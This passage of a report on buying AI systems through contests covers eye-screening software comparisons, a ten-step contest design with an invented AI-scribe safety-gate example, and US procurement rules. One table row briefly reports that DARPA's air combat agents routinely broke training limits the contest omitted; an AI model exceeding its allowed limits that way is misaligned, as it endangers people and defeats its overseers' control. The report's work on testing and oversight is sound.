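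NEC Health announced the study as a validation of its algorithm. The sensitivity figures support that, but the software also flagged 61% of people with no visible disease, compared with 26% for EyeArt. Six of the eight products have a second approved setting, meant for more severe disease, that raises fewer false alarms. At that setting, some of them still found nearly all the severe cases, so a buyer should compare settings as well as products.

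Most of the missed referable cases were not emergencies. Among 18,887 people with referable disease and good eyesight, each product cleared between five and 24 patients the program had urgently referred to a hospital for retinopathy. Clinicians had planned to recheck most of the other missed patients within one to six months. But patients cleared by the software would lose that earlier check and wait a year or two.

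The number of missed cases also depends on how common the disease is among the patients screened. Proliferative disease appeared in 1.47% of the veterans' visits in Atlanta and 0.10% in Seattle. Software with a sensitivity of 95.8% in both places would miss about 62 cases per 100,000 visits in Atlanta and about four in Seattle.

### Human graders and ethnic groups

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products did at least as well as first graders at finding moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease. For proliferative disease, they base this on the 95.8% of cases that first graders marked as referable, which equals OphtAI's result. But a second grader checks the photographs whenever a first grader notices any disease, and first graders noticed disease in 98.4% of proliferative cases. The researchers gave the software credit for flagging any disease, so 98.4% is the fairer comparison,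 and only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi reached it.

The human figure is probably too high, though. A second grader rechecked only a tenth of the photographs that the first had cleared, so most disease that the first overlooked was recorded as no disease. A product's correct flag on such a case would have counted as a false alarm.

*Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an outside review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises UK governments on screening, also found that three of the eight products matched human graders, but on referable disease. The three were NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup. Whether a buyer shortlists DRISTi or EyeCheckup alongside NEC and EyeArt therefore depends on which level of disease the buyer scores.

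Each product's sensitivity to severe disease typically varied by less than 2 percentage points across ethnic groups. The gaps were larger for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi found 91.0% of referable cases among white people and 83.9% among Black people, and Retmarker found 87.6% and 80.3%. Both also raised fewer false alarms for Black people, which suggests that it took stronger signs of disease for them to flag a Black patient. A different threshold might narrow the gap in missed cases, but with more false alarms.

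EyeArt had a different imbalance, in its false alarms. It found about 98% of referable cases among both Black and white people, but flagged 48% of Black people without referable disease, compared with 36% of white people. Human graders would catch most of these false alarms, so the extra work would fall mainly on the screening program.

### Vendors that declined

Most vendors stayed out of both comparisons. Five of 23 invited companies completed the US one, and eight of 25 took part in the English one, although companies had 15 months to submit their software. Both teams invited Google and the maker of IDx-DR, but neither company entered either one.

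Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some vendors may have declined because they feared poor results. Others may have had no plans to sell in the country or no staff to spare, and nobody outside the companies knows which reason was most common. If vendors with weak products were more likely to decline, the published results make the market look better than it is. Either way, a hospital can't use the entrants' results as evidence for a product whose maker declined. This is less of a problem in a purchasing contest, because a vendor that stays out can't win the contract.

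Lee and colleagues hid the companies' names to encourage them to enter. The English team published every name and still attracted a larger share of the companies it invited, so anonymity may not have been necessary. The makers of EyeArt, Retmarker and OphtAI entered both comparisons, but the US results are labelled only by letter, so outsiders can't check whether their products kept their rank in another country and with newer software.

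### From stored photographs to working clinics

Despite these results, the UK had not adopted the winners by mid-2026. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye* (2026) explains that the committee was not recommending automated grading and would take comments until August 3. The outside review had found some products accurate enough to try in live clinics, but it found no adequate evidence on their effect on patients or their cost.

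Screening programs take the pictures differently. The London program dilates patients' pupils and takes two photographs of each eye. The Scottish program takes one and dilates only when small pupils spoil the image. The difference between Seattle and Atlanta is a good reason not to assume a product's London score applies elsewhere.

Staff may also behave differently once software does the first reading. NEC's product would send about 73% of all visits to human graders, including many from patients with healthy eyes. The review found little evidence on how second graders would respond. If the false alarms led them to wrongly dismiss one more in every 100 flagged proliferative cases, about ten more people per 100,000 would go without referral, twice as many as NEC's software would miss by itself.

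Patients' behavior can matter more than either. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) describes a trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. Among those with referable disease, 35.9% of people given AI-supported screening saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of those given standard screening. That gap is larger than the gap in sensitivity for referable disease between the best and worst English entrants, and a test on stored photographs could not have measured it.

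Updates are a further difficulty. In its 2021 review, the committee judged version 2.1 of EyeArt safe, but the English comparison tested version 3.0.0. The 2026 review notes that most of these products receive regular updates that may change the algorithm, and it recommends continued monitoring.

No published study appears to have checked an entrant's score in either comparison against its performance after a clinic adopted it. The nearest evidence is older or concerns other systems. *Clinical and technical evidence*, from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, describes a 2015 study of Retmarker in a Portuguese screening program, but the study predates both comparisons. Scotland has long used iGradingM, whose owner did not enter the English comparison. A 2024 study listed in the committee's review found iGradingM less sensitive than human graders at detecting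 whether any retinopathy was present.

Even a program that wanted such a record would have trouble collecting it. Under the plan the committee is considering, human graders would recheck a random 10% of the people the software clears. For every 100,000 people screened, that check would find about four of the 41 proliferative cases that OphtAI misses and, on average, 0.5 of the five that NEC misses. The review suggests rechecking a larger share at first, which would protect patients and show sooner whether the software misses as few cases in the clinic as it did in the test.

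## How to design a competition whose result carries over

A buyer can avoid many of the problems described so far by designing a contest around the harms it wants to prevent. The table lists the ten steps in order.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the harms | Cases: DARPA's air combat agents routinely broke the training limits that its contest left out |
| 2. Turn each harm into a measurement | Measured: eye-screening products ranked differently depending on which disease researchers counted |
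| 3. Hold back data that resembles use | Measured: hidden scores on Kaggle closely followed public ones, but eye-screening results differed between Seattle and Atlanta |
| 4. Fix and record the tested configuration | Measured: at low effort, one model scored 17.5% or 98.0% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it |
| 5. Include hostile conditions and ordinary operators | Measured for conditions: face masks widened the gap between the best and the median system. Mostly reasoning for operators |
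| 6. Apply safety gates before ranking | Reasoning |
| 7. Report uncertainty and ties | Measured: correcting leaders' scores for luck brought them closer to their scores on other tasks |
| 8. Make small, staged awards | Reasoning, with some experience from Maven |
| 9. Retest after updates | Measured: chatbots' election answers shifted after updates. Reasoning that retesting prevents harm |
| 10. Compare field outcomes with scores | Reasoning |

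Most of this evidence shows that the problems exist, not that these steps solve them. Nobody appears to have checked whether contests that follow the steps lead buyers to choose safer products than contests that don't.

### Harms and measurements

The buyer should list the harms before it sees any products, or the list may reflect whatever is easy to score. For each harm, it should write down who would get hurt, what the system would have to do to cause it, and how anyone would notice. For example, an AI scribe might leave a drug allergy out of a note, and another doctor might then prescribe the drug. Someone who reads only the note can't tell that anything is missing, so the test needs a recording or script to compare the note with.

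A measurement needs a precise definition of failure and a count of the chances to fail. "Notes that omit an allergy, per 1,000 visits in which the patient mentioned one" is specific enough for two reviewers to count the same way, whereas "accuracy" is too vague. The buyer can also use this definition to work out how large the test has to be. If one patient in ten mentions an allergy, 1,000 ordinary visits contain only 100 chances to omit one, so the buyer may need to add more visits in which an allergy is mentioned.

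The buyer also has to decide who does the scoring. Language models are cheap judges, but Patel and colleagues report in their paper on predictive validity that in one industrial benchmark they scored 0.61 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for human experts. The paper also describes a checker that compares an agent's actions with steps people had marked as correct. On 450 hand-labeled runs, 99% of the runs it approved were correct, and it approved 95% of the correct runs. This method suits checks such as whether an allergy is in the note, but a person still has to decide whether the note is misleading.

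### Data, configuration and conditions

The test cases should come from the buyer's own recent work at every type of site where the system will run, including noisy and difficult cases. The buyer can give vendors some of the cases for practice and withhold the rest for the final test that decides the award. All cases from the same patient or site should go into the same set, so that vendors don't practice on people who appear in the final test. Someone else's test is a weaker substitute, because vendors may rank differently on it. Patel and colleagues cite a study of AI agents in which rankings on six benchmarks had correlations between 0.32 and 0.85.

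Before scoring, the buyer should record every part of the tested configuration and write it into the contract as the definition of the product. If the vendor hosts the model, the buyer can't inspect it for changes, but can save its answers to a fixed set of cases during the contest, run the same cases again on delivery, and ask for an explanation if the answers differ by more than they normally do between repeated runs.

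Hostile conditions include harsh environments, such as noise or jamming, and people who try to make the system fail. The buyer should report results under these conditions separately from those for ordinary use, as in NIST's ARIA program. The buyer should choose operators at random from the staff who will use the system and give them only the training they would normally get. Each operator should use every product, in random order, as in a crossover trial. The test should also measure the errors that remain after operators correct the output.

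### Safety gates and three invented vendors

A safety gate is a minimum safety result that an entrant must reach before its other scores count. Suppose a hospital group tests AI scribes from three vendors on 1,000 notes each. Note quality makes up 50% of the total score, price 20% and safety 30%. The safety score is the percentage of notes without a dangerous error.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
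|---|---|---|---|
| Note quality | 92 | 86 | 90 |
| Price score | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| Notes with a dangerous error | 30 | 3 | 7 |
| Safety score | 97.0 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Weighted total | 92.1 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
| Plausible error rate (95% limit) | At least 2.2% | At most 0.8% | At most 1.3% |
| Result at a 1% gate | Fails | Passes | Undecided |

Vendor A wins on the weighted total, although it makes ten times as many dangerous errors as B. Their safety scores differ by only 2.7 points, which changes the total by 0.8 at a 30% weight, while their quality scores differ by 6 points, which changes it by 3. Safety would need a weight of more than 55% for A to lose first place.

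A gate prevents a vendor from making up for dangerous errors with a low enough price. A weighted total still allows this, even if the safety scale is stretched so that a 5% error rate scores zero and a perfect record scores 100. The stretched scale does solve the problem in this example, because Vendor A would score 40 for safety and finish last.

The hospital group sets its gate at an error rate of 1% and wants 95% confidence that a product is below it. A product with *x* errors in *n* notes passes if

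$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{\,n-k}\le 0.05$$

The left side is the chance that a product with a true error rate of exactly 1% would make *x* errors or fewer. For B's three errors, that chance is about 1%, so B passes. For C's seven, it is about 22%, so C's record could easily be luck. A's 30 errors are far more than we would expect from a product with a 1% error rate.

A test of 100 notes would be too small to be decisive. The hospital group might see three errors from A, none from B and one from C. Even with no errors, B could plausibly have an error rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three. A wouldn't clearly fail either, because a product with a 1% error rate makes three or more errors in 100 notes about 8% of the time.

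The next table shows how many notes the hospital group needs for this gate and how often a product with a true error rate of 0.3% would pass.

| Errors allowed | Notes needed | Chance that the 0.3% product passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
| 3 | 773 | 80% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 90% |

A product as good as B appears to be would therefore fail the smallest test more often than it passed. Products with error rates closer to the gate need far more notes. If C's true error rate is 0.7%, it would need about 6,300 notes for an 80% chance of passing. If the gate were one error in 1,000 notes, products proportionally as far below it would need about ten times as many notes.

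Testing three vendors also gives unsafe products three chances to pass by luck. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the hospital group would need about 406 notes without an error, instead of 299. Vendor B's result meets this stricter standard too.

A product should not pass if its test result is inconclusive. If the hospital group accepted every product that had not clearly failed, a smaller test would let more unsafe products through, and vendors would benefit from having less evidence about their products.

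A gate can pass one product and reject another that is nearly identical. It also treats every product that passes as equally safe. The hospital group can reduce this problem by counting safety again in the ranking. The group also needs a basis for choosing 1%, such as the error rate in notes its doctors write themselves. If doctors make dangerous errors in 2% of their own notes, a 1% gate could exclude a product that would make patients safer.

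### Ties and staged awards

The buyer should publish a margin of error with each score and declare a tie when the test can't distinguish between two products. Patel and colleagues report that four teams in the AssetOpsBench contest tied for first on the public planning leaderboard, each with eight of 11 questions right. Declaring a tie lets the buyer choose on price or try both products instead of treating a lucky lead as evidence of greater safety.

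In a staged award, the buyer starts with a small order and expands it only if the product meets a standard set in advance. The hospital group could start using B in a few clinics and give C to 20 doctors. Staff would check each of C's notes against a recording before the doctor signs it. If every doctor sees 20 patients a day, the pilot would produce 6,300 notes within 16 working days. At five minutes per note, checking them would take 525 hours.

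The hospital group should set the number of notes before the pilot starts. If it checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look good, it will pass unsafe products too often. It would also do better to include more doctors with fewer notes each, since notes from one doctor tend to have similar problems.

Starting small also limits the damage if the product is worse than it seemed. If C's error rate were 1.3%, the highest plausible rate given the contest results, it would make about five dangerous errors a day in the pilot. With 500 doctors, it would make about 130 a day, too many for a small team to find.

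There is limited evidence for buying in stages, and Maven's trial contracts lacked clear requirements. A vendor may also provide unusually good service during a pilot because a larger order depends on it. Small hardware orders can be counterproductive because they give companies less reason to expand production than large orders like the Pentagon's for drones.

### Retesting and field outcomes

When a vendor changes its model, the buyer should run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine every case where the results differ. An update might fix 20 errors and introduce 20 others. The average score would not change, but the new errors could be more dangerous or harder for staff to notice.

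Reusing the sealed cases makes them less secret, because a vendor that hosts its own model receives every case it processes. The buyer should replace some of the cases each time it runs the test. It can reuse the rest to compare versions, but should be wary if a product improves only on the reused cases.

To check the contest's prediction, the buyer has to measure the same harm, defined the same way, after deployment. Complaints are not enough, since many errors go unnoticed. Suppose the hospital group buys B and checks 200 random notes a month against recordings. Over a year, it should find about seven dangerous errors if B's true rate is 0.3%, and 24 if the rate is 1%. An alarm set at 14 errors would be wrong less than 2% of the time in either case, if the errors are independent.

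Each audit record should include the product's version, so the buyer can connect a rise in errors to an update. The buyer could also check the contest's ranking by auditing a pilot of a lower-ranked product in the same way.

### M-25-22 and GSA's contract clause

The main US government guidance on these steps is Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a White House budget office memo known as M-25-22. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to renewals after that date. The table separates the memo's requirements from its recommendations.

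| Subject | What agencies must do | What the memo recommends or encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before award | Test the products offered, "to the greatest extent practicable" | Seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use, and consider testing on the agency's own network |
| Test data | Use data the agency has defined for its independent evaluations | Keep the data from the vendor and make it as similar as possible to the data in use |
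| Monitoring | Secure the right to evaluate the product regularly, and oversee its performance | Evaluate its value periodically, and set criteria for retiring it |
| New versions | No specific test | Require a new version to meet performance standards before deployment, or a return to the old one if it fails them |

The memo requires agencies to choose their own test data, but it only recommends that the data be kept secret from vendors and resemble what the system will handle in use, the two properties that do most to make a result carry over. It also places these rules under monitoring terms for the contract rather than under testing before award. An agency could therefore meet every requirement and still choose a winner using cases that vendors had already seen.

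Agencies may also let vendors do the later evaluations themselves. The agency must then watch the testing closely and, if practicable, require enough detail for someone else to verify or reproduce the results. This is a useful safeguard against vendors reporting only their best run, though "if practicable" weakens it.

The memo doesn't cover intelligence agencies, AI bought as part of a national security system, most AI bought for research, or common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors. So it probably doesn't apply to the Drone Dominance contests.

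GAO treated M-25-22 as current in April 2026, and OECD's July policy catalog entry, *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), describes it as setting federal requirements. GSA's contract clause has since added more specific duties. It took effect on October 19, 2026, and covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking could still change the clause's terms.

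*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) examines the clause's retesting terms. Before replacing a model, a vendor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions at the same time, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency may also run its own automated tests on the system its users work with, rather than on a separate copy.

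Thirty days would be long enough for the 16-day check in the scribe example. Fifteen days contain only about 11 working days, or 4,400 notes at the same pace, so the hospital group would need stored recordings or more doctors. An update that the vendor labels "minor" could still have a large effect on safety.

The clause offers less protection against changes within a version. A vendor must report a change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful within seven days of identifying it, but people may already be using the changed model by then. If another company controls the model, the vendor must pass on notice of the model's retirement within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the replacement. Will reports that agencies may suspend use at any time, which gives them a way to act on bad field results.

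Zava recommends that private buyers ask for similar terms and notes that testing tools can disappear too. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on the same day, so a customer that relied on the dashboard would have had to rebuild its tests just as it needed them.

### Objections

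This design takes much more work than a demonstration. In the scribe example, checking 3,000 contest notes at five minutes each would take 250 hours, and C's pilot would take another 525. That is reasonable for a hospital group with hundreds of doctors but not for a clinic with three. A small buyer can use published tests to exclude weak products and focus its own effort on the harm it fears most. Some gates would require too much checking even for large buyers. Showing that fewer than one note in 10,000 has a dangerous error would require checking about 30,000 notes and finding none, which would take 2,500 hours. The money might do more good paying people to catch errors in use.

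Delay can also cause harm if the new product is safer than current practice. Staged awards reduce this harm because some people can start using the product while testing continues, but they don't eliminate it. A buyer with good evidence that its current system is dangerous should accept more uncertainty about the replacement.

Testing and contract requirements may also exclude small vendors. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said GSA's clause had improved but could still make it harder for companies to sell to the government (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Small companies already have trouble getting in. GSA did not sign its first direct contract with a small business under OneGov, a program of discounted deals for agencies, until October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). The company, (US)AI, is separate from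 GSA's USAi platform.

In the AssetOpsBench contest, 24 of the 149 registered teams scored above zero and 11 completed both tracks. Of 300 attempted submissions, 53 failed the format checks. Patel and colleagues treat these losses as a measure of how much effort participation requires, but registration was easy, and many teams may never have planned to finish. Four of the 11 teams that finished were undergraduates, so at least some teams without a company behind them could complete the contest.

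A buyer can lower the barriers to entry by starting with a cheap screening round, paying finalists for their time, and supplying practice cases in the exact format of the test. A fair test may help small vendors more than it hurts them, because buyers otherwise often reward reputation, size or, as in Ontario, a local presence.

When test cases are kept secret, losing vendors and the public can't check whether the test was fair. The buyer can publish the harms tested, scoring rules, margins of error and some sample cases, and have an outside auditor inspect the rest. It can also release cases once it stops using them. M-25-22 only partly addresses this problem. Under it, contracts can't stop agencies from sharing test methods and results internally, but agencies don't have to publish them.

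Finally, a buyer needs to define clearly what it is testing for. AI still lacks universal tests, as NIST officials acknowledge, but a buyer can count missing allergies in its own clinics without one. GSA's clause lets the agency test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will she did not know exactly what that meant. A vendor can't prepare for such a test, and officials could use it to exclude a company they dislike.

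Even clear local tests cause problems if every hospital defines a dangerous error differently. Vendors then have to take dozens of tests, and hospitals can't combine their results to learn about rare failures. Hospitals could agree on a few definitions, such as what counts as a missing allergy, while each draws the test cases from its own patients.
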